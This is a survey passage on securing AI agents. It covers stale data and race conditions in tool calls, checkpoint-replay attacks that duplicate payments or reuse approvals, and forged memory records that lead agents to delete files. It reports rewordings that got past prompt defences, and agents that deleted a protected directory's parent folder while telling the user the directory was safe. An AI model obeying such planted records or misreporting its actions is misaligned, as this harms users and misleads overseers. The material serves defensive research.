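Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, estimated how common the gap is using the 97 tasks in AgentDojo. They removed prompt-injection tasks and tasks with fewer than two tool calls, which left 66, and reviewed each task's correct sequence of calls by hand. They labelled 56 of the 66 vulnerable because one call read something that a later call assumed hadn't changed. The label means only that a badly timed change could cause harm, and they didn't run live attacks.

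They tested three defences with GPT-4o, which is now an old model:

- Rewriting the user's prompt to discourage check-then-act plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor halted the agent when it was about to make a risky pair of calls. GPT-4o had picked out the risky pairs from the tools' descriptions. The monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's own solutions and 14% of those the agent planned.
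- Fusing two tools into one call removed the model's thinking time between them. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three in place, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% is hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66. Catching 14% of those plans would amount to about 12% of all tasks, so the figure may count only what the monitor flagged. If so, both percentages omit most of the vulnerable runs.

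Lilienthal and Hong describe the fused calls as atomic, meaning that nothing else can happen partway through. But a gap of 0.07 seconds remains, and another program could change the data during it.

### Web pages that change before the click

A browser agent can have the same problem within a single step. It looks at a page and spends several seconds choosing what to click, by which time the page may have changed. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they built and five real websites. On some pages, buttons moved or a pop-up covered them. On others, a value changed, such as a ticket price that rose from $500 to $700 when the user's limit was $600. On the rest, something expired, such as a one-time password.

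All ten agents failed when values changed or something expired. Seven also failed when the layout changed, mostly because they clicked on screen coordinates. The other three identified the button by its place in the page's code, so a pop-up didn't redirect their clicks.

The researchers' defence records changes to the page while the model is thinking. Just before the click, it checks the record and, if anything relevant has changed, cancels the action and alerts the user. The researchers added it to one agent and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. The share of cases in which the agent acted on an outdated page fell from 100% to zero, while a prompt warning the model about page changes had no effect. The defence added less than 0.05 seconds per step.

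About 0.13 seconds remain between the last check and the click. If planning takes anywhere from 10 to 15 seconds with equal probability, an attacker who schedules one change can place it in that window at most 0.13/5, or 2.6%, of the time. One way of timing the change succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials, and another succeeded in 3 of 1,000.

The larger drawback is probably false alarms, because a rotating advertisement can also cancel an action. The researchers acknowledge this but give no rate. A score of zero also doesn't show that the agent finished its task, since cancelling every action would produce the same score. On a page whose stock price updates every few seconds, an agent that needs ten seconds to think might never act.

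### Four remedies

| Remedy | In the release pipeline | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read again just before acting | Fetch the deploy rule once more, then deploy | The rule changes between the second read and the deploy |
| Make the write conditional on a version | Deploy only if build 513's record has the version the agent read | The deploy rule changes, which leaves the build's version as it was |
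| Hold a lock or lease | Keep the policy service from replacing the rule until the deploy is done | Others have to wait, and a lease may run out too soon |
| Let the target enforce the condition | The deployment service tests the rule and the approvals as part of deploying | The operator has left a condition out |

A second read shortens the gap between the check and the write but doesn't remove it. A lock prevents anyone from changing the rule during the gap, if every writer respects the lock. If the target enforces the condition, there is no gap, because the test and the write are one indivisible step.

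A conditional write closes the gap between checking and writing only for the record whose version it tests, and only if the target system compares the versions itself. Many systems support this, for instance through the If-Match header in HTTP, resource versions in Kubernetes (software that runs services across many machines) and condition expressions in Amazon's DynamoDB database. If the agent's own code compares the versions and then sends an ordinary write, the record can still change between the two steps.

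### The remedies measured on a database

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared these remedies on a PostgreSQL database. They scripted 16 kinds of operation, such as granting a role or deleting a file, and made a change in the gap before each write. Some changes made the operation unsafe, while others, such as an update to an audit field, were harmless. They tested each remedy in 3,520 trials.

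| Method | Unsafe writes | Safe actions blocked | Safely completed | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.22 ms |
| Read again, then write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.30 ms |
| Version tested in the write | 0% | 36.4% | 38.1% | 0.10 ms |
| Safety condition tested in the write | 0% | 0% | 74.4% | 0.19 ms |
| Row lock | 0% | 0% | 89.8% | 0.52 ms |
| Permission checked in another system, then write | 9.1% | 0% | 74.4% | 0.32 ms |

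Reading again did not help in this test because the change always came after the second read. When changes came at random times, the same method allowed at most 0.2% unsafe writes. In one busy configuration, writing without a check was unsafe 66% of the time. A second read is well worth doing where nothing better is available, but it gives little protection from an attacker who can time the change.

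The version test was safe, but it blocked the operation after 80% of harmless changes. Testing a condition such as "validation passed and not yet promoted" blocked none of them, but it protects only against hazards its author anticipated. The researchers tried five hazards outside the declared conditions, including an expired approval, and the condition test let all five through. The version test stopped the three that changed the record itself but missed the two that changed a different table.

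One of those two involved deleting a file just after another job had started to use it. Making the delete command search for such jobs worked if the new job was already on record, but failed every time the two operations overlapped. Having both operations take the same lock before checking fixed this, and raised the median time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

The version number must also come from the software around the model, not from the model itself. In a separate test, three small open models wrote the version they expected into their requests, and 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. Phi-4-mini gave a different version from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its requests. If a model has read version 17 but writes 18, and a harmful change has just produced version 18, the version check passes. There were no unsafe writes when the software recorded the version at the time of the read.

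A blocked agent may try again. When the notice contained only a version change and data from a replica, the models retried the unsafe action in 48.2% of cases. Replacing the replica's data with the authoritative state reduced this to 26.6%. Adding the condition that had failed reduced it further, to 1.6%.

### When no lock or enforcing target is available

The release agent's case is closest to the last row of the table, since the deploy rule is in one system and the release happens in another. Zheng, Long and colleagues suggest that the target validate a token for the permission decision as part of the write. The deployment service would then have to determine which rule is current, either by keeping the authoritative copy or by having the policy service hold back changes during a deploy.

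Locks also work poorly if the agent holds them while it plans. Lyu and colleagues ran ten workloads in which agents competed for the same resources. With conventional locking, agents deadlocked 0.81 times per trial, and running them in parallel was only 1.04 times as fast as running them serially. The usual alternative, redoing the whole task after a conflict, was slower than running them serially and used 1.83 times as many tokens. The row lock in the PostgreSQL tests avoided this problem because the software took it after the model had finished planning.

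Some targets offer neither option. A browser can't freeze a page while an agent clicks, and it can't reject a click because the button has moved. Jiang, Liu and colleagues propose adding both features to browsers. An outside company's service may accept a payment or an email but offer no way to attach a condition to it.

CoAgent, Lyu and colleagues' own system, repairs damage to such targets afterwards. Each tool has a way to undo its effect, and the system notifies an agent when something it has read changes, so the agent can correct its work. Actions that can't be undone, such as a payment, must wait until every agent ahead in a fixed order has finished. CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as having the agents take turns, and its correctness was within 5% of that method's. But it relies on the model to judge whether a change matters, and one inexpensive model got this wrong in 5% of trials. That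 may be acceptable for a configuration file the system can restore, but a rule about who may approve a release needs something stricter.

Even a perfect check at the moment of action can't catch a change that comes later. In one run, an agent read which software image a service was using and created a test copy from it 1.6 seconds later. The image was faulty, and another agent replaced it about two seconds after that. The first agent's information was still current when it acted, yet the copy kept the faulty image.

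### Repeating an action after a timeout

Suppose the release agent sends the deploy command and gets no reply. The command may have failed, or it may have worked and the reply was lost. If the agent tries again, it may deploy twice, and repeating a payment this way would be even worse.

An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a value to 5 is idempotent, but adding 5 to it isn't. A service can make other actions safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, a label that stays the same for every attempt at the same action. If the service has received the key before, it returns the earlier result instead of acting again.

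Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, combine such keys with a check before every retry. After an unclear reply, their software reads the target's state. It reports success if the action has taken effect and repeats the call with the same key if it hasn't. If the state is unclear, perhaps because the read came from a replica that hasn't caught up, the software waits. The check has to cover the whole intended effect, since an invoice record may exist but have the wrong amount.

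The software computes the key from the agent's identity, the action, its content and a rounded time. A retry would get a different key if it fell into the next time interval or if the model worded it differently.

### Restoring a checkpoint

When a framework restores an agent from a checkpoint, the model has to generate the request again and is likely to word it differently. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends $500 to Bob with a random reference number. The agent then contacts a service that Bob controls, and the service's malformed reply crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent pays Bob again with a new reference number, so the bank has no reason to reject the second payment.

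In tests on Claude Code with Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank, all ten restores led to a duplicate payment, while ten runs without a restore produced none. The result depends on the model generating the payment's reference number after the checkpoint. If the software had generated the number earlier and saved it in the checkpoint, the bank could have recognised the repeat.

The second attack reuses a single-use approval. An employee gets a manager's approval to delete one customer's data, has the agent delete it, and then rewinds the agent to just after the approval. The agent again holds an apparently unused approval, and the employee tells the agent to use it on another customer's data. Both attempts succeeded when the server checked only the approval's signature, but the server rejected them when it kept a list of used approvals.

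The researchers also looked at bug reports and documentation for 12 agent frameworks and found none that guarantees a tool call takes effect exactly once. They propose keeping a log of irreversible calls outside the agent. After a restore, a second model compares each new call with the log. If the intent is the same, the agent gets the recorded reply and the call isn't run again. If the recipient or another important detail has changed, the software blocks the call until somebody explicitly starts a new branch of the run. They haven't built this defence, and the second model could make mistakes. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) presents a machine-checked contract for how resuming should work and tests it on five frameworks.

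### Why a fresh token doesn't help

A system might give the agent a new single-use token for each approved request. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains why this fails. Suppose a user approves one transfer of $500, and the agent uses its token to make it. The reply gets lost, so the agent asks again. A system that tracks only used tokens treats this as a new request and issues a second single-use token, which the agent uses to transfer another $500 without a second approval.

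The researchers tested three model families on 282 high-risk actions, each with four kinds of uncertain outcome. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 10,152 runs, and the agent proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of them.

| What went wrong | Equivalent action proposed again |
|---|---|
| The confirmation got lost | 58% |
| The call timed out | 46% |
| The result was ambiguous | 31% |
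| The agent delegated or restarted | 24% |

These rates apply only after something has gone wrong, so they don't mean that agents repeat 40% of all actions. But the system that tracked used tokens issued a new token for each of the 4,036 repeats.

### A durable record of used authority

Xu and colleagues' solution, CapLease, keeps a lasting record of each approval and how much of it is left. For a reviewer's approval to release build 513 once, it works like this:

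1. The ledger creates one record for the action and the reviewer's confirmation, with a budget of one release. The action includes the user, the operation, all its arguments and the target.
2. If the agent asks again, the ledger returns the existing record. The budget stays the same.
3. Just before the release, the software marks the record "prepared" in one indivisible step, so only one of several competing workers can proceed. It also derives an idempotency key from the record.
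4. The software sends the deploy command with that key. When the receipt arrives, the ledger marks the record "committed".
5. If the receipt gets lost, the software repeats the command with the same key, however the model words its new request.

CapLease issued no second authorization for any of the 4,036 repeats and caused no duplicate effects in 12,000 tests that killed and restarted the software at different points. A simpler version that kept the same record on a server did equally well, so the protection comes from the lasting record, not the kind of token the agent holds. The whole sequence took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

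The target has to recognise the idempotency key. Otherwise the ledger can limit how many releases start, but it can't be used to determine whether an interrupted one took effect. The ledger also has to match differently written requests for the same action. In a test with 324 equivalent pairs, matching failed for 13.9%. Adding rules for each tool reduced this to 0.9%. Finally, the ledger has to be kept where no restore can roll it back, because a rollback would make used approvals available again.

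The order of events in the ledger also determines what happens when a reviewer withdraws an approval. The release can't start if the withdrawal comes before the "prepared" step, but CapLease continues with the same key if it comes later. If the software prepares a release at 11:29 and then loses contact with it, the release could therefore finish at 11:31 on a withdrawn approval. An operator who finds that unacceptable could have the software check whether the deploy went through and, if it didn't, ask for a new approval instead of repeating the command.

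## Enforcing the checks outside the model

Code outside the model runs every check described so far. A simpler design would put the evidence in the prompt and let the model decide. Each record would have a label such as "source: research agent, unverified, written 11:25", and the model would have standing instructions not to act on unverified records.

### The case for labels

A label adds a few words to the prompt and needs no keys, ledger or extra service. Zep's *Memory security best practices* similarly recommends that developers keep retrieved memory out of the system prompt, pass it through the least privileged channel the model's provider documents, tell the model to treat it as untrusted data, and store each item with its source and review state.

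Warnings also work well on some models. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) gave ten hosted models a forged memory record that called for deleting files. GPT-5.5 made the delete call in all 150 trials, but in none when the prompt told it to look for fabricated authority claims first. The same warning reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's deletions from 133 to none, but GPT-4.1-mini still made the delete call in all 150 trials.

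Zep's guide adds that labels don't remove the risk, and it leaves authorizing actions to application code. In the tests the Agentic AI Foundation reported, one in three cases of contamination got through despite a warning label.

### What happens when the model decides

In another experiment, Leong put two conflicting records in the agent's memory. One required the agent to preserve a project directory. In the other, the attacker claimed authority and called for a cleanup. The system prompt told the agent to consult its memory and didn't forbid deletion. Leong tried 50 wordings of the attack on 29 model endpoints, which produced 14,294 valid trials, and scored each trial in three ways.

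| What counts as a harmful deletion | Average rate | Status of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A delete call that names the protected directory | 1.21% | Fixed before the data came in |
| Also a delete call on a folder that contains it | 12.9% | Chosen after seeing the data |
| Any delete call | 20.2% | Upper bound |

The rates differ so much because none of the attack texts named a directory, so the model had to choose one and usually chose the parent folder. Deleting a parent folder normally deletes everything inside it, so 12.9% is probably the most useful figure, even though Leong chose the rule behind it late and only simulated the deletions. Two language models judged the replies that accompanied calls on a parent folder. In 62% of those replies, the agent reported a deletion and also stated or implied that the protected directory was safe.

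The average combines very different results. Under the 12.9% rule, eight endpoints never made a harmful call, while GPT-4.1-mini made one for 46 of the 50 wordings.

Prompt defences were easy to get around on the weaker models. GPT-5.5 ignored a forged record full of capital letters and override codes, but it followed a calm request for routine maintenance 84% of the time and one that appealed to a consensus every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted three of four rewordings, but it carried out the deletion in 69% of trials when the instruction was the third item on an ordinary task list. An automated attacker beat the strongest single prompt defence on GPT-4.1-mini within 50 queries but failed against Claude Sonnet 5 after 900.

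These experiments don't test labels written by the host. The forged records claimed authority in their own text, whereas an attacker can't edit a label that the host attaches. Such labels may work better, but their effect would still depend on the model's behavior, which can change without notice. Under the same conditions, GPT-4.1 made the delete call in 1 of 126 trials on one of the provider's backends and 16 of 74 on another.

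The figures here come from the revised version of October 2026, which withdraws several claims made in the first. The first version reported that GPT-4.1-mini recognised the forgery in 98.7% of trials and deleted the files in 99.3%. The recognition figure came from a keyword search that counted phrases such as "no indication that this is fabricated" as recognition. When Leong repeated the experiment, the two judges did not both find recognition in any of 150 replies. Leong also withdrew claims of having notified vendors and released the code, and a reported total of more than 256,000 trials, which the retained files don't support. The study has one author and no public data, and nobody has replicated it independently.

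### Leong's external monitor

Leong also built a monitor with two gates. The admission gate checks each record's HMAC, age and nonce before the record reaches the model. The tool gate allows a deletion only if the runtime holds a token for the target directory, and the token never enters the model's context. Leong tested the monitor with three models on a real directory tree.

| Test | Trials | Result |
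|---|---|---|
| Forged, altered, replayed or unsigned record | 750 | Monitor rejected all 750 |
| Signed record asks for a deletion, no token issued | 150 | No deletions |
| Signed record asks for a deletion outside the token's directory | 108 | No deletions |
| Signed record asks for a deletion inside the token's directory | 42 | Deletion in 31 |
| Legitimate deletion | 150 | Deletion in 120 |
| Legitimate listing or archiving | 150 | Tool call in 146 |

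In 1,350 trials, the agent never removed a file outside a token's directory. That result and the 750 rejections show that the code works as written, but not that it would withstand a determined attacker. The 750 rejected trials ended before any model ran, and because a tag made with the wrong key never matches, 75,000 trials would have given the same result. Robustness depends on whether an attacker could get around the code, for instance by stealing a key, exploiting differences between two parsers, or changing something between the check and the action, and Leong tested none of these attacks.

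A separate set of test attacks exposed one flaw in the code. The monitor accepted a record dated ten minutes in the future because the record's age was negative and therefore below the limit. Leong fixed the flaw, which only someone with a valid key could have exploited.

The most informative trials involved symbolic links, which are file-system shortcuts. The models tried 34 times to delete through a link that was inside the permitted directory but pointed outside it. Leong's check blocked all 34 attempts because it followed each link first, whereas a simpler check that only read the path would have allowed them.

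The 31 deletions inside the permitted directory (36 of 42 with a longer output limit) are a more serious problem. A legitimate service had signed text from an attacker, and the runtime held a valid token for that directory. The monitor could not determine whether the user wanted the deletion. Leong's monitor verifies the signer but doesn't track where the text came from. MemLineage or TMA-NM would have treated the record as external content, which can't justify a deletion without further approval.

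If a pipeline signs only its memory store, an attacker can still put a malicious request in a fake tool result, where no code checks for a signature. The admission check has to cover every channel that can carry outside text.

The tool gate is also still needed after bad content is removed. In another of Leong's tests, 37 models read prepared conversations containing an attack. Replacing the attacker's text with a notice reduced the average rate of harmful calls from 45.2% to 2.5%. However, GPT-4o-mini still made the harmful call every time in one scenario, apparently prompted by the rest of the conversation.

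### The assembled check

The admission check combines the tests from the earlier sections. It takes a record, the current task and the intended use, and returns one of five outcomes:

- ADMIT: the record may justify an action.
- INFORMATION ONLY: the model may use the record in an answer, but it can't justify an action.
- REFRESH: the host must ask a trusted source before using the record.
- HOLD: the action waits until a person supplies the missing evidence.
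- REJECT: the record never reaches the model.

```
check(record, task, use):            # use is "answer" or "action"
1  agent's state doesn't match anchor     -> REJECT, stop the run
2  malformed, or signature fails          -> REJECT
3  writer may not issue this kind         -> REJECT
4  wrong task, user or scope              -> REJECT
5  use is "action" and an ancestor
   is untrusted or unknown:
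       a trusted source exists            -> REFRESH
       none exists                        -> HOLD
6  not confirmed as current               -> REFRESH
7  use is "answer"                        -> INFORMATION ONLY
8  otherwise                              -> ADMIT

refresh(record, task, use):
   source sends the current version       -> check that version
   source has withdrawn the record        -> REJECT
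   no source or no reply, for an answer   -> INFORMATION ONLY, dated
   no source or no reply, for an action   -> HOLD
```

The anchor comes first because the later steps rely on stored keys, counters and revocation lists, which a rollback may have made obsolete. The signature comes next because, until it verifies, anyone could have written the other fields. Steps 3 and 4 need only local lookups and keep a bad record from triggering network requests. Step 5 comes before step 6, the freshness check, because a note that can't justify the action doesn't need to be current. The freshness check needs the network and its result goes out of date fastest, so it should run as close to use as possible. Step 7 limits a record's authority to what the task needs.

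The operator decides what counts as confirmation in step 6. For a production release, it could be a reply that the policy service signs together with a new nonce. For an answer, an unexpired copy is probably enough.

The host should also run steps 2 to 4 when an agent saves a record. Dash and colleagues note that agents typically store whatever the model decides to save, without validating it first. Checking then keeps bad records out, but the receiver still has to check later because a good record can expire after the agent saves it.

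### The deploy rule at 11:40

At 11:40, the release agent tries to ship build 513 with one approval. Its replica holds version 7 of the deploy rule, and the intended use is "action".

| Step | What the code finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's saved state and the ledger are both at entry 18, with the same digest | Continue |
| 2 | The signature verifies with the policy service's key | Continue |
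| 3 | The policy service may issue deploy rules | Continue |
| 4 | The rule and the task both concern production | Continue |
| 5 | The rule has no parent records | Continue |
| 6 | The rule expires at 12:20, but the policy service hasn't confirmed it for this release | REFRESH |
| Refresh | The service returns version 8, issued at 11:30, signed with the agent's nonce | Check version 8 |
| 1 to 6 | Version 8 passes every step | Continue |
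| 8 | The use is "action" | ADMIT |

The agent now has the right rule but can't deploy, because version 8 requires two reviewers. If a second reviewer approves at 11:52, the deployment service still has to check the rule's version and both approvals as part of the deploy. The tool gate also has to confirm that every argument came from the user or an admitted record.

Earlier steps stop the other bad records from the opening example. The forged version 9 and the altered version 8 fail step 2, and the test-environment rule fails step 4. The research agent's note fails step 3 if it claims to be a deploy rule. If it is an ordinary note, step 5 sends the host to the policy service, so nobody has to review it.

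If someone just asks the agent how many reviewers a release needs, version 7 passes as information only and the agent answers "one". That answer is wrong and could stay wrong until 12:20. The deploy gate limits the damage, but an operator who wants to prevent wrong answers can require confirmation for such questions too.

### What gets lost between controls

Different teams or vendors often supply a pipeline's memory, policy gateway, tool adapter and deployment service. Each component can work correctly while information is lost between them. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a gateway that approves a payment to "merchant 9". An adapter must then replace the name with an account number. If it fills in an attacker's account number and signs the result, the final check finds a valid signature and a permitted operation.

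During a release, the gateway could approve build 513, but the adapter that looks up the file to install could return build 512. The adapter's signature shows which component produced the instruction, not whether the file is build 513. Having every component sign again doesn't help, because a faulty component can also sign a wrong instruction.

CONTINUITY makes each component account for what it changed:

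1. A trusted issuer signs a grant for the task, which names the user, the agent, the permitted tools and limits on particular fields.
2. Each component has a contract, which lists the fields it needs, the fields it must leave alone and the fields it may change.
3. After its step, the component signs a receipt with hashes of its input and output. The verifier works out for itself which fields changed.
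4. Every permitted change needs evidence from an independent source. In the release example, the company's build registry would sign a statement that build 513 is the file with a certain hash.
5. If the whole chain verifies, the verifier issues a single-use permit for that exact action. The target checks the permit, the current policy and any revocations again just before acting.

Data from an untrusted source can still fill a field, such as an invoice amount, if a trusted validator signs a release for that exact value and task.

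Zheng and Yang ran 2,560 attacks, covering 32 kinds of fault in four domains with 20 variations each. CONTINUITY allowed no harmful effects, while the best partial setup, a policy gateway combined with a permit for the exact final action, allowed them in 65.6% of cases. CONTINUITY also completed all 700 harmless tasks and escalated all 200 ambiguous ones.

As with Leong's monitor, the zero mainly shows that the code follows its rules. Zheng and Yang, who founded the security company ZAST.AI, chose the faults and built the weaker setups, and the tests used no language model. The tests that removed one check at a time are more useful. Of the 128 combinations of fault and domain, 24 succeeded again when the contract checks were missing, and another 24 when one route to the target bypassed the permit. A pipeline with perfect receipts is still vulnerable if the agent can reach the deployment service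 through a shell command.

CONTINUITY also relies on trusted people and services. If the build registry is wrong, the pipeline will install the wrong file. The verifier also can't check whether the list of what the model read is complete.

A small pipeline probably doesn't need contracts. If one trusted program admits the records, fills in the arguments and calls the tool, it can keep the labels attached throughout. Contracts become worthwhile when the action passes through components that different people maintain.

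### Outages and offline work

If the checks fail closed, every release goes on hold when the policy service is down. An attacker who can't forge a rule could therefore still block releases by taking the service offline. Leong says the monitor's tests don't cover this loss of availability.

The assembled check blocks only actions, so the agent can still answer questions and prepare a release. For urgent fixes, the operator can set up an emergency route in advance, such as an override that requires signatures from two named engineers, covers one build, and expires within the hour. Without one, somebody will probably switch the check off during the first bad outage and may forget to switch it back on.

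Rules that are too broad cause a similar failure even without an outage. In one of Leong's tests, full enforcement cut successful attacks from 18.5% to zero, but it also blocked every harmless privileged request that came from a user or a tool.

Zheng and Yang distinguish missing evidence from bad evidence, which is a sensible basis for choosing between HOLD and REJECT. Their system escalates a supplier's invoice that nobody has validated, because it may be genuine. An invalid signature, however, is a reason to reject the input.

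An agent that works offline can fetch signed rules before it disconnects and use them until they expire. While offline, it can edit files or draft messages, and queue anything that can't be undone. When it reconnects, the host should run the whole check again on each queued action, since the rules may have changed. If an action has to happen offline, the issuer can give the rule that permits it a longer lifetime and accept a greater risk that the agent will act on an outdated rule.

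### Old records without metadata

An existing memory store may hold thousands of notes with no signature or recorded source. Rejecting them all would discard useful memory, but signing them all as trusted would be worse because any poisoned note would get a valid signature.

A better approach is to wrap each old note in a new signed record that lists its origin as "unknown" and includes the import date. Step 5 then prevents the note from justifying an action, but the agent can still use it in answers. The operator needs to trace only the notes that an action requires, and many of those will have a trusted source.

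Metadata can also be lost when content enters a new store. In Zep, labels on an imported document carry over to the facts derived from it, but labels on chat messages don't. According to the guide, customers can write this metadata, so application code has to set the security labels and must not accept them from the model. The firewall in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) follows the same principle, basing a memory's authority on the platform's metadata and not on the memory's wording.

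A policy may change during a workflow that runs for weeks. Zheng and Yang's system rejects permits issued under an older policy, so the workflow would then need explicit migration or a new authorization.

### Delay

The cryptography is quick. Verifying a CONTINUITY chain took a median of 4.21 milliseconds, and the whole sequence took 7.17 milliseconds. Those figures exclude time spent on the network and permanent storage, which will usually be longer. The proofs grow with the pipeline, from about 12 KiB for three steps to 49 KiB for 20.

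Extra round trips matter more. According to Zep's guide, voice agents often can't wait for the extra tool call needed to load memory the way Zep prefers. For these agents, Zep recommends loading as little memory as possible in advance and keeping the checks on actions. A caller is more likely to tolerate a pause before a payment than before every sentence.

The host can also avoid checking everything each time. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) proposes recording what each stored conclusion depends on, so that the agent can check those things when they may have changed. In its main setting, this was nearly as safe as checking everything and needed 37% fewer verification calls. The reduction depends on the writer recording those dependencies. For example, a release agent that saves "build 513 may ship" would have to note that this depends on version 8 of the rule and on two approvals.

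### Key management

Giving each principal its own key means issuing, storing, replacing and revoking many keys. Leong's prototype avoids most of this work by creating temporary keys inside one process, so it offers little evidence about the burden in production.

An operator can start with very few keys, because one signing service can sign for every writer on the same host if it records which channel each record came through. A separate key becomes important where records cross a trust boundary, such as when the policy service's rules reach an agent that another team runs. Zheng and Yang suggest that a single company may be able to use its existing identity system for services. Managing keys is harder between agents from different organisations, because each has to learn which keys the other trusts and which it has revoked.

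### Approval fatigue

Every HOLD uses up someone's attention. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents, by 400 repeat reviewers. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from people's first reviews to their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the change, and Yu and colleagues don't claim to have shown the cause.

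Some users stop reviewing altogether. The 2026 paper *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. It lists user review as a contributing factor in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had turned on automatic approval.

The content of the prompt matters too. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) showed 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt and asked each to approve or deny 12 agent actions. Half the actions broke a restriction the user had set, for example by emailing an approved recipient a file built from confidential data.

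| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. It is uncertain whether the last prompt did better than the log, since the plausible range runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best prompt, people approved about one in four unsafe actions. They were probably more attentive than a busy employee would be, since half the requests were bad and the session lasted only 20 minutes.

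HOLD is therefore a weak safeguard if the system uses it often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and argues that sending more actions for approval can make a system less safe. This is one reason the assembled check tries REFRESH first. When it holds an action, the prompt should show the exact action, the missing evidence and the user's original request, and the approval should lapse if any argument changes. A prompt such as "The policy service hasn't confirmed this rule; call its owner" gives the reviewer something to check, so they are less likely to guess than if they only see "Allow deploy?"

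An operator can also test whether the reviews work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests occasionally giving reviewers a faulty proposal, with the action blocked so that approval has no effect. If reviewers usually approve these proposals, the agent is in practice acting without supervision.

### A minimal version for low-stakes use

A personal assistant that answers questions and drafts messages doesn't need signatures or a ledger. Four measures cover most of the risk:

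1. The application writes the source, date and review state on each record. The model can't set or change them.
2. The search query itself excludes unwanted sources. If the application filters the results afterwards, unwanted records may already have used up the result limit and pushed out good ones.
3. The model treats everything it retrieves as information only, and its answers give the date of anything that changes over time.
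4. Code outside the model blocks or asks about any tool call that sends data, deletes something, spends money or changes permissions. It takes sensitive values, such as a payee's account number, from the system that holds the official copy.

Anyone who can write directly to the store can still forge a record or restore an old one, and the assistant may repeat a planted falsehood. These risks may be acceptable if one person uses the assistant and can undo its mistakes. If several users share its memory, or the operator wants it to take consequential actions without asking, the operator should add signatures and confirmation from the source, starting with the records that those actions depend on.
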